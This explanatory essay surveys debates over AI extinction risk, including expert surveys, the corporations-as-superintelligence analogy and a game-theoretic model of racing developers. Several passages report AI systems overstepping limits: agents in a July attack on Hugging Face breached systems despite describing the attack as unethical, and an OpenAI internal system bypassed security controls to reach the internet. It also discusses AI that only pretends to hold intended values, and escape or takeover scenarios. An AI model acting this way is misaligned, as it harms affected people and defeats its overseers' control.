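Nobody can check a probability of human extinction the way weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. She is right that the figure is a judgement and not a measurement, and the same is true of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

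The researchers' answers also shift with the wording in ways that are hard to defend. In the December 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

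Selection bias is another problem, because only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to take that survey replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached its last page, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the questions, but this doesn't rule out bias from the far larger number who never began. People worried about AI may have been more eager to take part, though researchers at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, are probably underrepresented.

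Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question among people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject. The interviews that produced Nanda's estimate have the same weakness, because Palisade Research found interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that they are not representative.

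Critics, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, also object that the 2023 survey's question suggests the idea of extinction to respondents. AI Impacts replies that four versions of the question received similar answers. But all four mentioned extinction or something like it, so similar answers don't rule out an effect of mentioning it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

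These results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other, more likely harms. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same about authoritarian control and about rising inequality, and 46% said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. The question covered only the next thirty years, but the answers suggest that most researchers are more worried about how people will use AI than about what it will do by itself. A small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 found the same, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

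Many of the estimates are also not independent of each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Since the models learned from text that discusses the surveys, their agreement with the latest human median adds almost no new evidence. People in the field read the same surveys and essays, which can influence their estimates too.

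Forecasters who give low estimates may also be assuming that governments will act. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that some optimistic forecasters probably expect regulation to prevent a disaster, so their optimism would not be an argument against regulating. Williams assumes that governments won't act, which may partly explain why his estimate of 70% is higher than the superforecasters'.

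In the latest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, but we can learn a little more than that from the survey. If the argument for AI risk contained a simple mistake, we would expect more of the people who understand the technology to have dismissed it.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), they consider AI important and compare it with electricity, the car and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted to them.

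Their main reason is that an invention does little until people turn it into products and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, stresses that a model's high test score does not show that a product built on it will be useful. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new tools slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences, and this delay gives people time to discover faults. The two argue that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They therefore expect existing institutions, with some strengthening, to be able to keep AI under human control.

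The two have kept to this view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, readers began to say it had vindicated the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replied that a single product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. In June 2026 their newsletter still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They also say that their worldview and its rival can each seem self-evident to the people who hold it, so it's hard to say what would settle the matter.

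Critics doubt that adoption will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, makes much the same points as an earlier reply by Scott Alexander, with another year of evidence. Its author suspects that people, the author included, like the original essay because they want it to be true, which may explain its popularity but doesn't show that it is wrong.

The Hugging Face incident raises a more serious difficulty, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks could not have protected anyone from it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security measures would have protected people, and that companies learn from accidents. Their answer is plausible for accidents on this scale, which people can survive and study, but it would not help with a first accident from which there was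 no recovery. The two sides disagree about whether such an accident is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position also fits badly with the claim that institutions are the greater danger. Anyone who cites them to dismiss the risk from AI has to think fairly well of existing institutions, but if companies and governments are as badly misaligned as some critics believe, it's hard to rely on those institutions to manage a powerful new technology safely.

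### Grace's objections to the argument

Grace accepts that machines may surpass people, but questions whether their goals would be dangerous. One of her objections is that "goal-directed" can mean different things. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20°C without trying to control the power station. A more sophisticated system might make detailed plans and forecasts to run a supermarket chain well, without ever considering seizing the world's resources to increase sales. She calls systems that push towards an outcome without pursuing it at every opportunity "pseudo-agents". She argues that companies may well prefer them, much as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to those who pursue the firm's success by unexpected means.

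Another objection is that an AI's values may not need to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and a world shaped by someone else's is not usually a catastrophe, so a small error in training might be tolerable. Those who disagree often argue that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose.

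Grace also describes what the world would look like if she were right, which makes her objections unusually easy to check. In one of her scenarios, most customers want systems that turn an input into an output, as early language models did, and few want systems that act on the world. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes companies using agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts, so that scenario looks increasingly unlikely. In another, agents are common but rarely do anything shocking. The July attack counts against this scenario, although the agents involved were confused and wasted effort, which makes them more like Grace's pseudo-agents than like ideal pursuers of goals.

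The incident also exposes a weakness in the analogy with faces. A program that has learned what faces look like will draw good faces because its training rewarded drawing them. The agents had learned enough about human values to describe the attack as unethical, but took part anyway. A system can represent human values accurately without acting on them. Grace acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a system only pretends to have the intended values, and says its values could then be almost anything.

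### Whether the extinction story is marketing

Other sceptics think the argument gets more attention than it deserves because it helps to sell AI. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express by a policy scholar at IIT Bombay, points to the roughly one trillion dollars that investors have put into data centres and language models in six years. It argues that a technology that might destroy the world seems powerful, and so worth buying. It also argues that words such as "agents" and "messages" exaggerated what happened in July, which the designers of the test should have prevented. It concludes that if anything is a threat, it is the economics of the industry.

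The software carried out a real breach, whatever words we use to describe it. The complaint about vocabulary still has some merit, since "wanting" and "believing" may be poor descriptions of what happens inside a model. Marketing doesn't easily explain who is worried, because most of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys do not work for the leading companies. Their median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024.

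Some insiders have also acted against their interests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of racing to build systems they cannot control. Hubinger replied publicly that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a company can still profit from its employees' honest fears. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, when asked about marketing, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the lab pays her.

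Grossman (2026) argues more moderately in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that existential risk deserves some attention, but that apocalyptic scenarios are a convenient distraction for anyone who opposes ordinary regulation. Many of the harms he describes come from people trusting AI too much. He says the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed a primary school, killing more than 100 children. He also mentions an insurer that allegedly profited from using an error-prone model to refuse claims. Less trust in the software would have helped in both cases, whereas the extinction argument concerns systems that work extremely well.

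## Whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences

The argument for AI risk concerns a system that is more capable than any person, pursues a goal its makers would reject and resists correction. Several writers think modern corporations already fit this description. Some conclude that fear of AI is misplaced, while others treat the history of corporations as a warning about AI.

### Where the analogy comes from

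Tim Maly's post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013) gave the idea its slogan. The *singularity* is a hypothetical moment when self-improving machines begin to change the world faster than people can follow. Maly starts with a story about an AI that seeks presses of a button, which people push whenever it answers correctly. Once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and has the button pressed at high speed. He suggests that profit may have worked like the button. In his account, companies long earned profit largely by making things that improved people's lives, and then became able to earn it by reshaping the world to suit themselves. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole economy. Maly admits that he wrote the post hastily and that its claims about the benefits of profit might not survive scrutiny.

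Others had made similar comparisons before him. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and had ended by 1918. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made the comparison in an academic paper, *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). A standard textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and Kuipers argues that a corporation qualifies. A large corporation is distinct from even its most powerful member, as Apple showed when it forced out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Competition removes companies that neglect their own survival, so the remaining ones behave as if they had a drive to survive. Kuipers considered the danger from robots very small. He feared that corporations might subjugate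 people, but not that they would drive them extinct, and he thought people could avoid subjugation.

Two science fiction writers took up the idea in December 2017. In his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and compared them to the *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He argues that every company has revenue as a hidden goal of this kind, because a company without revenue goes bankrupt or gets bought. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil companies, road builders and insurers around it, at a time when road crashes were killing about 1.25 million people a year.

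Regulation is the usual check on corporations, and it gave cars seat belts and crumple zones. But regulators often come from the industry they oversee, and their rules arrive late. Uber had operated for years before Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross dismisses the singularity as a religious idea in disguise, but he expects the law to cope even worse with "true AIs", because they change faster than legislators can respond.

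### Chiang's argument

Ted Chiang draws a more dismissive conclusion in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, which BuzzFeed News published on 18 December 2017. He begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like. It could as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems, as a ruthless maximiser.
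2. A system clever enough to outwit humanity should be able to ask whether what it is doing is a good idea, as most adults can. Chiang calls this ability *insight*.
3. Technology companies already behave like the ruthless maximiser. They chase growth whatever the side effects, face few outside controls, and give their staff no reward for using insight.
4. Technology leaders imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they have been ruthless themselves.
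5. Their fear is therefore sincere but is no sign of a real threat from AI. People should worry instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Chiang accuses technology leaders of *projection*, which means unconsciously attributing one's own traits to someone or something else. He considers a cruder explanation, that the warnings are a ploy to distract the public, but rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would benefit from such a ploy, was complacent about AI. Chiang asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he does not want to abolish it.

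Chiang's claims about superintelligence are the weakest part of his argument. One reader of a reply to Chiang pointed out that a mathematician who cared only about theorems would still have a use for more computers, and building them would take material. A system can also understand an objection without acting on it, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Chiang's own account of companies supports this, since he says the people in charge of them presumably do have insight.

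He returned to the subject in March 2021 in an interview with Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast, and writers now quote his answer in different wordings. In a later column, The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, Klein quotes him as saying that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". A University of Notre Dame notice, Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, instead quotes his remark about technology in general, that people fear "how capitalism will use technology against us". The transcript, which a blog reposted as Klein's *Ted Chiang* (2022), contains both remarks, one shortly after the other. The podcast later reran the episode as *Why Sci-Fi Legend Ted Chiang Fears Capitalism, Not A.I.*, a stronger claim than anything in his answer. He said "most" fears, and added that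 not all technology would become benign in a fairer society.

When Klein asked about people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, Chiang imagined a world run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income, where people would worry much less about new technology. That is persuasive about unemployment, but a safety net would not protect people from extinction. Chiang also discounted extinction because he expected software to advance slowly, from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse and then a dog. That forecast doesn't depend on the economic system, and software has since improved at skilled work much faster than it suggests.

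### The replies

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered the essay in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that companies resemble a superintelligence, and puts both in a wider class of "non-human optimizers" that includes evolution and electoral politics, an idea close to his "Meditations on Moloch". Facebook's staff know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. He objects to treating the resemblance as proof that AI is harmless. A fusion power plant would resemble a star because both work the same way, but nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible because stars exist, and if anything, one working example of a mechanism makes a second more credible.

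Alexander is equally sceptical of the charge of projection, because a determined critic can make it against almost any belief. As a parody, he explains black holes, which do exist, as the invention of superstar physicists who draw money away from the humanities and so imagine stars that suck in everything nearby. The charge is also historically wrong, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument for AI risk before technology billionaires adopted it.

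The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström endorsed this reply in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). He summarises Chiang as saying that only capitalism is a real danger, because capitalism exists and superintelligence does not. He calls this a non sequitur. His criticism of that argument is fair, but the summary slightly misrepresents Chiang, who relies more on the charge of projection than on the fact that no superintelligence exists yet.

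In *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*, the economist Joshua Gans criticises the other half of the essay, arguing that antitrust scrutiny already restrains the large technology companies and that many businesses manage online without Google. Chiang had claimed that Facebook offered no paid version without advertisements simply because it didn't want to. Gans's explanation is that users would probably pay less than the advertisements earn. He also finds the structure of Chiang's argument puzzling. If people believe in runaway AI only because they have seen how powerful companies are, he reasons, a sceptic about AI ought to show that this power is exaggerated. Chiang instead insists that it is real, and Gans cannot tell whether Chiang thinks AI is a problem.

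Later events partly support both men. American courts ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising. In 2023, under pressure from regulators, Meta began selling an ad-free version of Facebook in Europe. The companies had the market power that Chiang described, and courts and regulators could act against them, although it took years.

Some commenters on Alexander's post defended Chiang. One, komponisto, said that the essay is about capitalism, not AI. On this reading, Chiang claims only that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI, and he does not argue that AI is safe. Another, yodelyak, added that companies driven by money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so reforming them would reduce that danger too.

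This defence fits the essay's closing appeal to companies, but not Chiang's statement that "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". That is a claim about AI, which he supports mainly with the projection theory. Without that claim, his essay would be compatible with the common-cause view that the same competitive pressures make both companies and AI dangerous.

### Companies and a superintelligence compared

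The analogy can also be used against the usual argument for AI risk. One objection AI Impacts has published is that the argument "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations", which have not wiped out humanity. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain why corporations are safer than AI.

| Property | Large company | Hypothetical superintelligence | Difference as companies automate |
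|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many tasks at once, but each decision takes human time | Long chains of decisions in seconds | Shrinks |
| Copying | Can duplicate procedures, but must recruit and train people | Could copy all its skills onto any suitable computer | Shrinks |
| Unity of purpose | Owners, managers and staff want different things | Copies might share one goal | Probably shrinks |
| Dependence on people | Needs workers and customers | Might need neither | Shrinks for workers, more slowly for customers |
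| Exposure to law | Has a registered name, assets and officers | Might have no fixed location or assets | Little change on paper, but the law falls further behind |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise, but cannot redesign its employees' minds | Could rewrite its own methods | Shrinks |

AISafety.info, an introductory website, uses Bostrom's distinction between intelligence that is superhuman in speed, in quality or through the collective work of many parts. Companies come close only to the collective kind. A company can design every part of a smartphone because people can work on the pieces side by side. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board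 game Go in 2010 could have hired a very strong player, but would not have played much better than that person.

A simple model shows why adding people helps so little with work of this kind. Suppose each employee proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 ideas will average about 115, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 132, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Someone also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that helped it win the game, but expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Managers who had to approve every move would probably have rejected it.

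Companies are safer than the analogy suggests because their purposes are divided. Kuipers reviews American case law and finds that directors may consider workers, customers and the environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. Executives also fear prison, and employees can refuse orders or talk to journalists. A company that tried to kill everyone would need help from people who would themselves be killed. It is uncertain whether copies of an AI would be more united. The agents in the Hugging Face attack organised themselves within days, but they also obstructed each other.

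Most companies may also die too young to carry out a long-term plan to destroy humanity, as *The singularity already happened*, a response to Maly, suggests. Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 today. These short lifespans are only mildly reassuring, because companies often leave an index through a merger, after which their activities may continue, and because the makers of leaded petrol did enormous harm without planning to.

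Companies can improve themselves only slowly, partly because managers often don't know what their staff have discovered. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. This problem was part of the reason OpenAI failed to act on the early signs of the July attack. A company can change who reports to whom, but its people will have much the same abilities as before.

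Automation removes many of these limits. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts a company's computers as part of the organisation, so a company that builds better software for its own use is improving itself. Stross says companies keep employees only while they do their jobs more efficiently than software. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander considers what would happen if owners automated entire companies, including management. Companies would then no longer need human workers, and ordinary people would lose much of their influence over them.

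These differences shrink as AI takes over work that people used to do. A fully automated company might be close to a superintelligence, but its behaviour would then depend on the goals and abilities of its software. The analogy would be most accurate for such a company, which is also where it would be least useful for dismissing concerns about AI.

### What the analogy can establish

The history of companies shows that a system can be dangerous without being malicious or conscious. Cigarette makers employed many intelligent people with ordinary human values, yet still sold a product they knew was killing their customers. An organisation can thus pursue a goal that most people would reject, even when many of its members understand what is wrong with it.

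The same history gives reason to doubt that people would correct a misaligned AI in time. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades, even though governments had the power to ban it and its harm built up slowly enough to give them time to act. Chiang finds it ironic that a society that never aligned Facebook or Amazon with the public good hopes to align AI. But that failure is a reason to be less confident in AI safety, which undermines his advice not to worry.

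The two failures have different causes, however. Governments could have ordered refiners to leave out the lead much sooner. But even a determined government could not order AI companies to use a reliable alignment method, because no one has one. A reader of Gans's post was more hopeful, suggesting that AI might turn out to be easier to make ethical than Silicon Valley. That is possible, but we can't tell from experience with companies.

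The analogy also cannot be used to estimate the probability or scale of harm. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* uses the same comparison to argue for optimism, because corporations have done great good as well as great damage. But the companies people have lived alongside were slow, internally divided and dependent on human labour, and a superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. The harm that companies do shows how an organisation can be indifferent to the people it affects, but it does not show that AI will be catastrophic. The argument that AI could cause extinction also depends on people being unable to stop it.

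## How competition between developers raises AI risk

A fully automated company would be only as safe as the software running it, and the companies now writing such software are competing with each other. Some people who see incentives as a larger risk than AI think this competition is the main danger, because developers would handle AI far more carefully if they did not fear losing to a less careful competitor. To judge this argument, we need to know how much competition should reduce caution in theory, and whether developers behave that way.

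### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

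Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader takes complete precautions, the follower can win by reducing its safety to just under 0.7. It prefers that to losing, so the leader has to cut its own safety. This continues until the leader's safety is 0.3. The follower could then overtake only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, a leader who is ahead by *Δ* chooses a safety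 level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, face less pressure. If they all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cost is an extra risk of disaster if it wins, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

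*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

and if *µ* is at least *en*, every team takes complete precautions. In an intermediate case, where teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks.

The table applies the formulas to a race in which *µ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
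| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, and adding teams usually doesn't either. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. A high *µ* also makes the race safer overall, because differences in capability then matter more than any time a team could save by skipping precautions.

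Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know about capabilities. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' take the fewest risks, since they cannot tell whether they are weak or whether a rival is close behind. But knowing every team's capability is not always worse than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of only 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. These results do not cover knowledge of precautions, and they assume that the teams cannot make a binding agreement.

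### What developers did in 2026

In the model, the leader takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead. Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 closely resembles this behaviour. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

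In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, a more modest request than asking for the slowdown itself. The letter is good evidence of how insiders see their situation, although people who work for a company have some reason to blame competition for its decisions.

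OpenAI's conduct in September is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a team already at equilibrium gains nothing by becoming more cautious alone. After an internal AI system bypassed its security controls and reached the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable systems. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the company also postponed its plan to sell shares to the public.

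OpenAI may have been protecting itself, because another escape could have brought lawsuits or driven away customers. The model leaves out such costs. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, similarly argued that developers need some degree of safety for their systems to be useful at all. If unsafe AI tends to harm its developer before it harms everyone else, competition reduces caution less than the model predicts. This protection would fail if humanity could not recover from the first serious accident.

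On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, so it looks like a clearer case of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause.

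However, the sacrifice was small. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to the length of the waiting period. He supposes that if six more generations of models follow once AI systems begin to improve themselves in earnest, the waits would add up to just 12 weeks. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Investors apparently did not penalize this amount of caution, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

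In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes competition can also reward safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the model's terms, precautions would then help a team's score as well as hurt it.

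His evidence is his own experience of recruitment. He admits that the strategy has a drawback, because it works best for the leading company, and a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's progress therefore draws others into both races, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best current practices are inadequate. The effect on recruitment could be real but much weaker than the pressure to release better products.

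### Attempts to slow down together

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why calls for restraint may fail. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a developer that cuts precautions also risks a disaster that would hurt the developer itself, so cutting them is not always its best choice. The model therefore includes some races in which everyone is careful, such as those with a 0% risk in the table.

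On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed coordination in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Companies don't normally welcome a rival's plan to hold them back, so their response suggests that they would prefer joint restraint to racing, although they give up nothing by endorsing a plan until they have to follow it.

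The leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts a report by the news site Axios, found that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Like the fish farmers' first pact, the accord sets no fixed penalty for a company that breaks it. The laboratories have also only partly kept their promise to admit evaluators. thezvi writes that they let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

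The result about knowledge gives another reason to limit what evaluators disclose. Companies need to know that their rivals are taking the agreed precautions. But if an evaluator also revealed that a rival had almost caught up, the leader might cut its precautions. Evaluators could report publicly on safety and keep findings about unreleased capabilities confidential, although the two are hard to separate when the danger comes from the capability itself.

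An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, and neither mentions a limit on development. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. This reasoning is consistent with the race model. The talks could still help by reducing enmity. In the model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving enmity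 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

Basu thinks the United States should seek an agreement with China, but should not race ahead even if it fails to get one. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them, and suggests that a balance of power might encourage restraint with AI too. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that teams merge because they worry about an accident, which is less likely with fewer competitors. Basu is more worried that a handful of very rich people could use AI to end democracy, and he proposes a tax on extreme wealth to prevent it. His nuclear comparison applies poorly to accidents, because deterrence restrains people who control their weapons, not an AI system that nobody controls. A balance of power also did not prevent the false alarm of 1983.

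Since October the companies have moved from asking for coordination to asking for laws. Amodei wants Congress to require independent audits, to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and to let regulators block dangerous training or releases. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants these laws because he thinks a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They also called for common standards, so that companies that take time over safety do not lose to those that don't. These requests fit well with the fish farming model, in which each farmer would have gained from an enforced rule but lost money by filtering alone.

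According to Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. The objection is partly wrong, because the proposed law would cover only developers of the most advanced systems, but the law could still make it harder for a new company to become one. In the model, fewer competitors usually make the race safer, so the law could both reduce the risk and protect the profits of the companies that asked for it. Their self-interest is a reason to examine the law's details, but it does not show that the law would fail.

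### Whether capitalism causes the race

O'Neill and colleagues see an economy organised around endless growth as a deeper cause of AI risk than rivalry between particular companies. They argue that this economy rewards developers for profit, speed and market dominance, all of which conflict with safety. They also fear that AI built in it will learn to pursue growth as its own goal and treat people as resources. They call the mismatch between the economy and human wellbeing the *economic alignment problem*, and think it must be solved before AI can be aligned.

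Their remedies come from *post-growth economics*, which holds that rich countries should stop treating growth as a goal. Developers would practise *satisficing*, meeting several needs adequately instead of maximising one quantity. Governments would cap the energy or computing power available to AI, and favour tools that help people with particular problems over agents that act for them. The leading laboratories would become collectively owned non-profits, or governments would replace them with an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

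Several of these measures would plausibly slow the race. A single international laboratory would cut the number of teams, and a cap on computing power would limit everyone at once. But both could work in a growing economy, so they don't depend on the broader theory. Changing ownership alone might achieve less. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and within four years it added a profit-making arm to raise the money it needed to compete. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that OpenAI was operating in a growth economy, but a reformed laboratory would be in the same position until most of the world had changed.

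The claim about what AI would learn is the weakest part of the argument. A company's desire for profit does not automatically become the goal of its software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a public laboratory could have set them the same test. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the risks would "likely be much less" in a post-growth economy, but they do not support this with a model or a comparison of real economies.

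The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related case in a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, describing the conflict over AI as capitalism versus humanity. Critics answered that states without capitalist economies would race too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and its safety record was no better than its rivals'. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In China, the state sets many of the priorities for AI and directs part of the investment, for reasons of security and national strength as well as profit.

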